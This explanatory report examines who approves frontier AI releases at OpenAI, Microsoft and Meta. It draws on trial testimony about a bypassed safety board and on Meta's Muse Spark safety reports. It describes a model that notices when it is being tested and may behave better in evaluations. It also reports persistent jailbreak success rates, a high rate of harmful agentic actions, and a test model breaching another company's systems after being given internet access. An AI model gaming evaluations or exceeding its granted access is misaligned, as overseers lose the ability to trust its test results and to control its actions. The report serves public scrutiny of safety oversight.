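The evidence is strongest for the third episode, because one of the people involved described it under oath. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started xAI, sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. On 6 May the court played a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer during the episode.

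Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). The model was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper successor to GPT-4 that OpenAI announced on 6 November 2023. According to AI Directory, a site that summarises technology news, Murati checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive and former general counsel. His account did not match Altman's, and she sent the model to the safety board anyway.

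If that is right, the model did get its review. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury a harsher version, in which Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Murati's testimony supports the claim about the false statement but counts against the claim about the release. Her reported testimony establishes at most an attempt to bypass the safety board, which a colleague stopped.

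Molo put his version to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert witness on how nonprofits should be run. Schizer said that directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. The principle is sound, because skipping a review removes a safeguard whether or not the model proves safe. But Schizer was assuming Molo's facts and had no firsthand knowledge of what happened. He estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 from Musk's side so far.

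It is possible that nobody lied. GPT-4 Turbo was a variant of a model that the safety board had already reviewed, so a lawyer could reasonably have wondered whether it crossed a new threshold. An offhand remark to that effect might have reached Altman as a clearance. Murati rejected that reading when she testified that Altman had not told her the truth, but she was giving her belief about his state of mind. There are no published thresholds that might help an outsider judge the question.

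OpenAI seems to have decided internally whether a model needed review, with its chief executive, lawyers and technology chief settling the question. In the reported testimony, Murati, an executive responsible for building the models, insisted on the review. Nobody at Microsoft appears in this account, although the main reason for having a joint board was to get a second company's scrutiny.

In her other evidence, Murati complained that Altman would say one thing to one person "and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. This makes her account of the GPT-4 Turbo conversation more plausible but doesn't prove it. She now runs Thinking Machines Lab, which competes with OpenAI, and Musk also has a rival company. But she risked a perjury charge if she lied, and Kwon could have contradicted her.

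Altman testified the following week. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), he accused Musk of having wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it, and Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Toner and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever to attack Altman's credibility. The trial transcript would show whether Altman also answered Murati's claim about the safety board.

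An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The case was about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman acted wrongly over the safety approvals.

### How Microsoft responded when the directors fired Altman

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, eleven days after the company announced GPT-4 Turbo. Their public reason was that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Tasha McCauley, who voted with Toner to dismiss him, told the Oakland jury in a recorded deposition, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

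Altman's statements about the joint safety board were also statements about Microsoft's own reviewers, so Microsoft had reason to care whether they were accurate. If he had overstated the approvals, Microsoft's members of the board could have said so. Microsoft instead offered jobs to Altman and any employees who followed him, which strengthened his position, and within days he was back in charge. Nadella spent much of his two and a half hours of testimony on that weekend, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). Microsoft's lawyers stressed throughout the trial that much of the quarrel between Musk and Altman predated the company's involvement.

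In Microsoft's defence, the directors did not publicly mention the safety board when they fired Altman, and Nadella may not have known that the approvals were part of their case. Microsoft also faced the collapse of a partner that many of its products depended on. Still, when OpenAI's directors tried to discipline Altman, Microsoft, which shared the safety review with him, used its influence to keep him as chief executive.

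Toner and McCauley left after Altman's return. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". OpenAI has since built up its internal oversight. According to its progress report for the Paris summit (OpenAI, 2025), a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, and a committee of directors oversees major releases.

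### Whether the safety board still operates

Microsoft and OpenAI have changed the terms of their partnership twice since then. On 28 October 2025 they announced a new agreement, under which Microsoft held a stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI's restructured business, worth about $135 billion. When OpenAI announced new investors and partners in February 2026, Microsoft said the October terms were unchanged. The two companies amended the agreement on 27 April 2026, and Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) both published the amended terms.

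| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Exclusive until artificial general intelligence (AGI); rights last through 2032 | Non-exclusive; rights last through 2032 |
| Where OpenAI can sell | Developer access (the API) only on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, except for US national security customers; other products on any cloud | All products on any cloud, though new ones normally ship first on Azure |
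| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Continue until an expert panel verifies AGI | Continue through 2030, up to a total cap |
| What the announcement includes on safety | "Appropriate safety guardrails" for Microsoft's use of models after AGI | Nothing |

Neither announcement mentions the Deployment Safety Board. A brief joint statement in September 2025, as published by Microsoft, referred only to a "shared commitment to safety". Microsoft's February 2026 framework does not mention the board either, though this is weak evidence because the framework mostly covers other models. The announcements are summaries, and the contracts behind them could contain a clause on joint review. The October text says the agreement "preserves key elements" of the partnership, but the elements it names are commercial.

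Other evidence suggests that OpenAI's safety decisions have moved elsewhere. The day before the October announcement, OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general, who was reviewing its restructuring. The published terms give the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent "an effective approval right" by contract with the business (California Attorney General, 2025). An internal committee with that power would reduce OpenAI's need for a joint one. But the two could coexist, since OpenAI's committee has no evident authority over what Microsoft does with a model it has already licensed.

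Public records are therefore not enough to determine the safety board's status. It may still meet under the old rules, it may exist only as a formality, or the companies may have let it lapse.

Even if the safety board survives, the April amendment has probably weakened Microsoft's position. When developers could reach OpenAI's models only through Azure, Microsoft could in practice obstruct a release by declining to host it, whatever the board's voting rule was. OpenAI can now offer the same model on another cloud. Microsoft would still lose some income by objecting, because it keeps its shares and, until 2030 or until payments reach the cap, its portion of OpenAI's revenue.

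OpenAI's hold over Microsoft is harder to judge. Microsoft can use OpenAI's models through 2032, including any that come after AGI, as long as it applies "appropriate" guardrails. The announcement does not specify who decides what is appropriate. The October agreement also freed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. That makes the two companies more direct rivals and gives OpenAI more reason to hesitate before telling Microsoft's reviewers frankly what an unreleased model can do.

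If the companies have let the safety board lapse, an OpenAI model reaches Microsoft's customers after OpenAI approves it internally and Microsoft then reviews the product. The framework would not require Smith and Scott, or whoever Microsoft's executive officers are, to approve the model unless Microsoft had heavily fine-tuned it. The Office of Responsible AI might still advise on the product, but no published rule would make anyone at Microsoft responsible for deciding whether the underlying model was safe enough to release.

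## Meta's chief AI officer and director of alignment and risk

Meta, unlike Microsoft, publishes the job titles of the people who approve its most capable models. One is the chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who also leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds the models. The other is a director of alignment and risk, who works for Wang. Meta's framework does not name the director, who is most likely Summer Yue, a researcher who joined from Wang's previous company.

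### From "a leadership team" to two offices

Meta's first framework, the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, was as vague as Microsoft's about who made decisions. Meta (2025) wrote that "a leadership team" would decide whether to approve a model for release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. "Senior decision-makers" would take part throughout development, and a footnote gave "senior-level decision-makers" the final say on how much a model would help an attacker. Outsiders could not tell whether these were three groups or one.

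Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced it in April 2026. Its change log lists the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk as "responsible decision-makers". Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), describes the new version as strengthening how the company makes deployment decisions. That description is fair on the narrow question of who decides.

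Meta also changed the rules that the officers apply. In 2025 a model reached the top risk level, "critical", only if it would "uniquely enable" an attack that could lead to catastrophe, meaning the model was an essential factor. Under version 2 a model can be critical if continuing to develop it could "substantially contribute" to such an attack, which only requires it to be a material factor. More models should therefore count as critical. But Meta changed the label on that level from "Stop development" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the label on the next level down, "high", from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

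The change is smaller than the new labels suggest. The old text already let Meta resume work on a critical model once it had found adequate safeguards, and the new text still bars the release of a high-risk model until safeguards have cut its risk to "moderate or lower". If Meta has loosened anything, it is the condition for continuing to develop a critical model, which it describes in two ways. In one place the risk must fall to moderate or lower, and in another it must be "within acceptable levels", which Meta does not define.

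Version 2 covers models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and smaller ones that are "reasonably likely" to be more capable in a dangerous area than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones elsewhere. Meta does not specify who makes that forecast, although a wrong one could keep a model out of the process. The new version does close the gap that Microsoft's Bing test in India slipped through. Before Meta tries a model on a small share of its users, staff must run a preliminary assessment if the model is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than earlier ones.

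### What each officer can do

| Decision or duty | Who holds it under version 2 |
|---|---|
| Assigning the risk level, before safeguards | Chief AI officer and director |
| Approving a release, or requiring more tests or safeguards | Chief AI officer *or* director in one clause; the chief AI officer's approval in another |
| Tightening access to a critical model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) | Chief AI officer and/or director |
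| Overseeing the whole process of testing and mitigation | Chief AI officer |
| Carrying out that process and writing the reports | Director |
| Providing the director's staff, money and computing power | Chief AI officer |
| Confirming changes to the framework | Both |
| Ordering a halt to development | Nobody specified |

Meta first tests a version of the model that has no safeguards yet. It withholds some of these tests from the teams that train the model, so that they cannot train it to do well on them. The two officers use the results to assign a risk level, which determines the safeguards Meta must put in place before it can consider a release. Staff then estimate the residual risk. The research or product teams review that estimate, with reviewers from other disciplines "as needed", and one of the officers makes the decision.

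Meta publishes some of the score thresholds it uses to rate risk, so its officers' judgement is easier to check than that of Microsoft's executives. For hacking, testers give the model simple puzzles and ten tries at each. If it scores below 75% in every category, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower for that kind of attack. A model that does better has to attempt harder tasks, such as breaking into a simulated corporate network without setting off alarms.

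The thresholds for safeguards are looser. One of Meta's examples uses BioTIER, which tests whether a model refuses to give information that could help someone develop a biological weapon. A risky model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical tricks to get around its safeguards. A model could therefore give in to these tricks up to 60% of the time and still meet the example standard. Meta calls these figures illustrative and may raise them for more capable models. The officers have to judge whether meeting these minimums is enough.

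### If the two officers disagree

If the director thinks a model's safeguards are too weak but Wang wants to launch it, Wang can approve it alone, because the deployment clause leaves the decision to "the Chief AI Officer or the Director." The later accountability clause requires only the chief AI officer's approval. The director's objection has no formal effect under either clause.

The director probably cannot release a model over Wang's objection. The word "or" in the deployment clause would allow it if that clause were read alone, but the accountability clause requires Wang's approval for deployment. Since the deployment clause refers readers to the accountability clause, the stricter requirement presumably prevails. It is also hard to imagine a director launching a product against the boss's wishes.

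Meta may simply have written both clauses so that Wang could give approval in general terms and let the director handle routine releases. Some models might then go out without Wang having looked at the results. Meta has not explained how the clauses fit together.

The director has more power over the risk level, because Meta's wording gives that decision to the chief AI officer "and" the director. If the director rates a model high-risk, Wang rates it moderate and neither gives way, the model has no level, so Meta cannot work out which safeguards it must add before considering a release. At least on paper, the director could hold up a launch by refusing to agree.

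But that rating describes the model before safeguards. Wang alone can conclude that the safeguards have worked, because Meta does not require both officers to agree on that. The director can insist on a high rating, which would require some safeguards, but cannot insist that they be good enough.

One of Meta's rules on hacking guards against a hasty launch without depending on either officer. If a model does well on the simple puzzles, Meta treats it as high-risk and will not deploy it until testers finish the harder tasks. The director can also refuse to confirm a change to the framework, which might matter if Meta wanted to lower a pass mark.

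Meta has no published procedure for breaking a deadlock between the two officers. Neither has to record an objection or take it to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, or to the board. Meta promises to publish a preparedness report for each major release, covering its test results, its reasons for deploying and the internal process behind the recommendation to deploy, but it does not promise to disclose whether the two officers disagreed.

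### Alexandr Wang

Wang founded Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models, in 2016 as a 19-year-old student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He became Meta's first chief AI officer in June 2025, according to Meta's official biography, *Alexandr Wang*. *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025) reported that he arrived as part of a $14.3 billion deal between Meta and Scale. In a memo to staff, Zuckerberg put the company's foundation-model, product and fundamental research teams into the new division, along with a new laboratory for the next generation of models. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, joined to lead the division with Wang and run its AI products.

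According to Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*, Wang has led both the division and TBD Lab, the unit that develops its models, since a reorganisation in August 2025. The research team that reviews a new model's residual risk may therefore be Wang's own. Microsoft's likely approvers, Brad Smith and Kevin Scott, are further from model development.

The stakes of each launch are high for Wang. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, called Muse Spark a bellwether for Zuckerberg's spending on AI. Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, put the bet at more than $100 billion and reported that Meta's finance chief warned failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Analysts cited by Fortune (2025) said investors want the models to improve Meta's products and so sell more advertising. In September 2026 Meta introduced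 Muse, a personal assistant that can carry out long tasks for its users and runs on models developed under Wang (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026).

Zuckerberg appointed Wang, who presumably reports directly to him. Zuckerberg has staked a great deal on Wang's division and might dismiss him over a safety scandal. He might also dismiss Wang for falling behind OpenAI and Google, which is a constant risk.

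### Who the director is

Yue was vice president of research at Scale AI and joined Meta in July 2025 to work on alignment and safety alongside Wang, according to TBPN Digest's *Meta's Super Intelligence Lab talent surge* (2025). The digest summarizes a talk show and misspells her surname, so it is a weak source for details. She had previously spent six years at Google DeepMind.

Her title is less certain. In a widely shared story, an AI agent started deleting her inbox against her wishes, which she called a "rookie mistake". 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox* described her as the superintelligence lab's "director of safety and alignment" and elsewhere as its "director of alignment", neither of which quite matches "director of alignment and risk".

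Yue is probably the officer the framework refers to, because journalists often paraphrase job titles and one laboratory is unlikely to have two directors of alignment. But Meta could have created a separate post that combines alignment with risk, or given the job to somebody else since.

Yue may be the officer best placed to object to Wang's decisions. She worked at the company he ran and moved to Meta within weeks of him. That history could make her slow to oppose him, or it could make it easier for her to tell him bluntly that a model is not ready, since people who have worked together for years can often be blunt with each other.

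The director of alignment and risk depends on Wang, who supervises the director and controls the budget under the framework. Meta requires Wang to provide enough people, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art" risk work. This is useful because a director who is short of testers can point to a written commitment. But Wang has to keep that commitment, and Meta does not give the director a route to the board if Wang doesn't.

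Outsiders have little evidence of whether the safety teams have what they need. In June 2026 the division hired three founders of Virtue AI, which makes AI security tools, and some of their staff to strengthen its work on the security of AI agents (Axios, *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*, 2026). By October the two sides had parted. In *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, Gold (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson saying that the arrangement "didn't work out as planned", which doesn't explain what went wrong.

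### Checks from outside the division

Meta's framework includes a "lines of defence" model, and four other checks could in principle catch a mistake by the two officers.

Meta's company-wide review of new launches is probably the most useful check outside Wang's division. Staff must show that they have sufficiently reduced a product's risks, and reviewers verify the safeguards before launch. Because the review is mandatory, it may be the only such check that applies to every release. Meta does not specify who runs the review or whether its reviewers could stop a launch that the chief AI officer had approved.

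Meta has also been automating parts of its risk reviews. In May 2025, NPR reported, based on internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments and was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new and complicated ones. In October 2025, Meta laid off some of the staff who did such reviews, according to the New York Times.

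By Meta's description, a new frontier model should still go to human experts. Automation is more likely to affect what happens afterwards, when product teams add the model to one app after another and each addition looks minor. Under the framework, a small modification to a model inherits the original's risk level. This is sensible for most changes, but it relies on somebody noticing when a change is not small.

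An "internal governance function" also periodically reviews how Meta manages risk and monitors whether product teams comply with the rules. Meta promises it enough access and resources but does not name its head or say whom that person reports to. Because the reviews are periodic, the function is better placed to find a pattern of careless approvals than to prevent those approvals.

The board of directors is above it and oversees product and regulatory compliance. Meta does not give the board a role in approving models or require the officers to tell it about close decisions. The board's independence is limited because Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes, according to Fortune. That control lets him replace the directors, who can question him but cannot easily replace him.

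The last check is a complaints protocol, which Meta was still developing when it published version 2. Employees will be able to report breaches of the framework, or a serious danger to the public, confidentially and, if they wish, anonymously. Meta promises regular updates to anyone who files a report, and protection from retaliation for those who report in good faith.

All reports will end up with the internal governance function, the chief AI officer and the director. This makes sense for most complaints, because if an engineer notices that testers skipped an evaluation, the two officers can order it done. It is a problem for complaints about either officer. An employee who believes that Wang approved a model against the evidence would be sending that accusation to Wang, and a small team can often guess who wrote an anonymous report.

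The governance function would see the complaint too, so Wang could not hide it on his own. But Meta makes no exception for reports that accuse a recipient. California's SB 53 includes one in a similar rule. It requires large developers to share employees' safety reports with their officers and directors every quarter, but does not require them to share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. Meta could add the same exception to its protocol without changing anything else.

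### Why Meta might want the builder to decide

There is a serious case for letting Wang decide. The usual remedy for a dangerous model is more work, such as retraining it or adding filters, and Wang can order that work, assign engineers to it and postpone the launch. A risk officer outside his division could refuse approval but would have to persuade the division to fix the problem. Safety staff inside the division also see a model while it is still in training, when changes are easier to make.

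Publishing the job title also helps regulators, journalists and Meta's directors know whom to question if a release goes badly. It will give New York's attorney general a specific commitment to enforce once the state's law takes effect.

Zuckerberg has also made a commercial argument. He said in September 2026 that companies face heavy liability if their AI causes harm, and Meta had delayed the rollout of Muse for extra checks, according to Kanchwala in *'Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities'*. The delay is some evidence that Meta's leaders will put off a product they badly want. But liability is a weaker safeguard against the catastrophes the framework is meant to prevent, because an engineered pandemic would do far more damage than any company could pay for.

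The argument from Wang's technical competence is more doubtful. Scale supplied data for most of the leading AI models, so he knows the industry well, but he is not a computer scientist, and Goldman suggested that Meta's researchers might resent his appointment for that reason. He would have to rely on specialists to judge whether a model could help somebody build a weapon, as most chief executives do. This works if the specialists can safely give him unwelcome advice.

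Meta's director of alignment and risk may not be able to act as independently as a bank's risk overseers, because the director checks the work of a division whose head supervises them, sets their budget and can approve a model without their consent. These powers are a stronger objection to the design than Wang's dual role, because they would remain even if Wang were unusually cautious and would matter more if his successor were not.

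Meta could fix much of this without taking the decision away from Wang. If Meta changed "or" to "and" in the deployment clause, to match the clause on risk levels, the director would have a written veto. The veto would be stronger if the director reported to the board or to an executive outside the division, because Wang could then no longer remove the director.

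## How Meta decided to release the Muse Spark models

On 8 April 2026, Meta published the framework that gives its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk their powers, and released Muse Spark, the first model family from Wang's division. Outsiders therefore had no chance to comment on the rules before the two officers applied them. Muse Spark was probably a fairly easy first case. Meta described the model as "small and fast by design", according to Fortune (2026), and wanted to validate its training methods on it before building larger models.

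Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, gives the fullest account of the decision. The division's own safety and security staff wrote it, and it lists Summer Yue as the contact, which makes it a little more likely that she is the director.

### Who approved Muse Spark

Meta calls the chief AI officer and the director the "key decision-makers" on Muse Spark's risk ratings. They consulted the company's legal, policy, risk and compliance teams throughout development and testing. The review ended with agreement on the scope of the release, confirmation that the safeguards met legal and policy requirements, and "sign-off on the risk threshold determinations".

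That sign-off covers the ratings, and Meta does not say which officer approved the release itself. The first use of the framework therefore did not settle whether one person's approval is enough. In practice the rating nearly decides whether a model is released, because a model rated "moderate or lower" after safeguards has met the framework's main condition for release. Wang presumably approved the release, since one clause of the framework requires it. The governance account does not mention Zuckerberg, the board, or any objection from the teams consulted.

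Before the final assessment, Meta gave early versions of the model to a small percentage of its product users. It had already done a preliminary risk assessment and turned on the chemical and biological safeguards. That is better than Microsoft's test of an early GPT-4 in India, which Microsoft ran without its safety board's approval. But Meta does not say when it ran its trial or how many people took part. It promised to report incidents and test results from such trials, but only for future models.

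### The evidence on biological and chemical weapons

Meta's testers considered three bad outcomes: people with little skill making a weapon of low or medium impact, skilled people making a known high-impact one, and a well-funded group inventing a new one. Meta rates a model high-risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to any route Meta has identified to these outcomes.

Muse Spark scored 49.7% on a virology lab troubleshooting test, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta judged the model's biological knowledge and lab troubleshooting to be well above the level of human experts. Meta also ran tests closer to an actual attack, which covered acquiring, producing and delivering a weapon. The model scored 50% on the biological tasks and 66.7% on the chemical ones.

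Meta concluded that Muse Spark was "likely reaching" the high-risk level without safeguards, and elsewhere that it could not rule this out. The officers therefore gave the model an unwelcome rating on the basis of doubt, as cautious decision-makers should. The rating was only a small burden, though, because it required safeguards that a company with a mass-market chatbot would want anyway and did not stop the launch.

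The safeguards have three layers. The model refuses dangerous requests, Meta's systems detect and deter people who keep trying, and other systems look for worrying patterns in a user's activity over time. The deployed system scored 98% on BioTIER, the refusal test for which the framework gives 80% as an example standard. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 75.4%. Outsiders can compare the refusal scores with those of other models, but they can't check the two monitoring layers, because Meta withholds the details to avoid helping attackers.

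The officers also had evidence of weaknesses. In a broader test of Meta's content rules, attackers who adjusted their approach over several turns succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 31.7% against Claude Opus 4.6. That test covered all kinds of forbidden content and left out the product's extra safeguards, so it is weak evidence about biological weapons specifically. Outside testers found "a handful" of working attacks on the system, and Meta fixed most of them before launch, which implies that some remained unfixed at launch.

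Meta acknowledged that Muse Spark might pose similar risks for the third outcome, the invention of a new weapon. It put off a full assessment until a later release called for one, reasoning that the model would be available only through Meta's own products, without an API for outside developers. However, VentureBeat quoted Meta's launch announcement as offering a "private API preview to select users". The preview may not have started when the safety staff wrote their report, or they may have thought it too small to matter. If it had started, the approved safety case didn't quite match the release.

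The narrow release also helped the officers accept a poor result on loss of control. In a test that counts a model's harmful actions when it works as an agent, Muse Spark acted harmfully 47.7% of the time, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Meta said agentic tests like this one were not yet relevant to its chatbot, and rated the overall loss-of-control risk moderate or lower. Meta also rated the hacking risk moderate or lower. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the puzzles on a standard hacking test at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Claude Opus 4.6, and completed none of ten harder attack scenarios.

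### A model that notices it is being tested

Apollo Research independently tested Muse Spark and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness (a model noticing that it is being tested) that Apollo had yet observed. This is a problem for sign-off because such a model may behave better in tests than in use, giving whoever approves the release evidence that is too favourable.

In Meta's own follow-up tests, Muse Spark wrote that it suspected it was being tested in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks but only 2% of samples from Meta's internal ones. Meta then checked whether this suspicion affected the model's behaviour and found an effect in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or the launch decision. They mostly used publicly available material, which Meta thinks may have contributed to the result.

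Meta has fairly good reasons to trust its capability ratings. Muse Spark almost never mentioned being tested during the dangerous-capability evaluations, and Meta did not find sufficient evidence that it underperformed on purpose. The testers also used a version without safety training to estimate the model's maximum capabilities. Deliberate underperformance on the biological tests could only have made the model look safer, and the officers still rated it high.

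The rating after safeguards is more vulnerable because it depends partly on refusals, and a model that suspects a test might refuse a request that it would answer for a real user. Meta's figures include only the suspicions that the model writes down. In a footnote, Meta concedes that a sufficiently strategic model could make a whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone can't rule this out.

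The blog Virtual Uncle quotes Meta's conclusion that evaluation awareness "was not a blocking concern for release". This suggests that someone at Meta considered whether the finding should stop the launch and decided it should not. Meta has not said who made that decision or whether anyone disagreed. The quoted conclusion is the closest the public documents come to showing the officers weighing a reason to delay Muse Spark.

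### Twenty days without the report

When Meta released Muse Spark, it wrote as though the safety report were already available: "Our Safety & Preparedness Report details the specific evaluations behind this finding". The report is dated twenty days later. Meta may have posted an earlier version, but if it didn't, the public had only Meta's summary for those twenty days. In that summary, Meta wrote that the results "demonstrate strong safeguards across all the risk categories we measured".

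That wording is hard to reconcile with the 44.6% success rate of the most persistent attacks on the model's content rules. An outside expert reading only the summary could not have known to ask about that result. Before the model was in use, they also could not have questioned the decision to postpone the assessment of new biological weapons.

Late scrutiny still has some value for a model that runs on Meta's own computers, because the company can fix or withdraw it. The report is also detailed, running to more than 150 pages, and includes many results on which rivals did better. But outsiders could influence only what Meta did next, because the officers had already decided. Making publication of the report a condition of release would be an obvious improvement.

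Meta has since published a safety report on time. The announcement of the next numbered version, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, and its safety report are both dated 9 July 2026.

### Contemplating and version 1.1

Before that, Meta's officers had approved Muse Spark Contemplating, a mode in which several copies of the model work on a problem together and reason for longer. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), dated 3 June, staff ran only a "targeted subset" of the April tests and relied on the same safeguards. Fortune's launch article had already described the mode in April, so either Meta held it back for eight weeks or some users had it before the report came out.

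The table compares the evidence for the three releases.

| | Muse Spark (April) | Contemplating (June) | Version 1.1 (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 49.7% | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Practical knowledge of dangerous pathogens | 55.7% | 60.9% | 61.9% |
| Refusals on BioTIER | 98.0% | 95.4% | 97.7% |
| Hacking puzzles solved at first attempt | 65.4% | Not run; assumed the same as April | 92.9% |
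| Honesty under pressure | 89.1% | 82.5% | 95.7% |
| Chemical and biological risk before safeguards | High | High | High |
| Hacking risk before safeguards | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | High not ruled out |
| All risks after safeguards | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Officers mentioned in the governance section | Both | Both | Neither |

The shortcut on hacking was defensible for Contemplating. Users could reach the mode only through a chat window, without the tools a model needs to break into a network, and Meta had already tested Muse Spark with such tools. Meta also predicted that, for the same amount of computing, the new mode would not make the model meaningfully better at attacks. The officers accepted that prediction without a measurement.

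Version 1.1 needed a fuller assessment because Meta was opening the model to outside developers, who could connect it to their own tools. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) found that the largest change was in hacking. Meta could no longer rule out a high rating in that area for the model without safeguards, so the model needed new protections. After it was trained to refuse, 3.9% of attempts to get its help with catastrophic cyberattacks succeeded, compared with 18.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

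Meta also improved the model's behaviour as an agent before letting developers use it as one, cutting the rate of harmful actions in the agent test from 47.7% to 1.1%. Together with the April restriction, this is good evidence that Meta sensibly kept the model away from uses where a known flaw mattered, then reduced the flaw. It is less clear how much of the drop would carry over to real use, since a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

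In July, Meta kept the high biological rating for the first two outcomes. Its summary of those results gave no rating for the third, although Meta had said in April that a future release might trigger that assessment. Meta also stopped mentioning the two officers and referred only to "oversight and decision-making processes". Yue was the only contact for the April report, Yue and Nathaniel Li shared the role in June, and Li was the only contact in July, which may reflect an ordinary division of work. Meta didn't state in the July document whether Wang, the director or both approved the most significant change in the model's risk so far.

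Meta released version 1.2 on 5 August, saying it had "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Better coding often makes a model better at hacking, the area where Meta had just raised its rating. Meta does not appear to have published a safety report on version 1.2, or on version 1.3 in September. In April it had promised further reports on versions that "may present distinct risk profiles". The officers may have decided that these two did not, but if so, Meta hasn't published the reasoning.

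### The hold on version 1.3's max mode

On 2 September Meta released version 1.3 without its most powerful setting, "max reasoning". Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) that the setting would come "shortly after we finish additional safety testing". IntuitionLabs, a software company, later listed the setting as available.

This is the clearest public case of Meta delaying part of a Muse Spark release for safety. It suggests that somebody with authority would not release the setting until the tests were complete, even in a week when, by Axios's count, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all made major model announcements. It is equally possible that testing ran late and Meta didn't want to postpone the whole launch. Meta has not said what the tests covered, who asked for them or what they found.

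The delay did Meta little harm in either case, since customers could use the rest of version 1.3 immediately. Meta was also confident enough to announce the coming setting while the tests were still running. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, already had results for max reasoning on launch day, so Meta had not withheld it from every outsider. Zuckerberg's account of a delay to the Muse assistant, mentioned earlier, also suggests that Meta's leaders will wait for checks they expect a product to pass.

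There is no sign that a Meta model has failed a safety check. "We have not yet had to pause," Wang told Axios in *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). He added that Meta had increased its spending on safety to avoid hitting "any of the guardrails". Axios contrasted Meta with other leading laboratories, which had paused work over safety concerns.

Wang's statement could mean that Meta's models have been safer or less capable than its rivals', or that Meta needs a stronger reason to stop. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because, according to the same article, a Meta model in testing had breached another company's systems after a contractor gave it internet access. If that happened before the interview, Meta did not consider it grounds for a pause. Fixing the contractor's mistake may have been enough, but outsiders cannot judge without a public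 account of the incident.

The public record also does not show whether the director has ever opposed Wang. It contains no refusal or disagreement, which could mean that testers raise problems early and engineers fix them, or that nobody wants to tell Wang no. The ratings show that the officers will call a model high-risk when safeguards can lower the rating. No public case yet shows how they would treat a model that stayed high-risk after safeguards as its launch date approached.

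### From closed to open weights

The main restriction on Muse Spark in April was that Meta did not release its weights. VentureBeat described the launch as "proprietary only", a break with Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone could download. Meta had commercial reasons to withhold the weights, but this also mattered for safety. In the April report, Meta's testers assumed that users had no access to the weights, and they did not test what would happen if somebody retrained the model for a malicious purpose. The officers' moderate rating therefore did not cover an open release.

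In August Zuckerberg publicly argued for open models (ABC News, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model*, 2026). In September Meta would not say whether it would release the weights of version 1.3 (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). On 12 October it introduced a more capable series (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026), and three days later it published the weights of a model called Muse Spark Open. The file name of the picture in the announcement suggests that Muse Spark Open is a form of version 1.2.

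Releasing a model's weights weakens all three layers of safeguards that Meta relied on in April. Two of them, detecting persistent misuse and monitoring users over time, require Meta to see what people ask, which it can't do when they run a copy on their own machines. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises that the model runs on a high-end desktop computer. The third layer is refusal, and people who have the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

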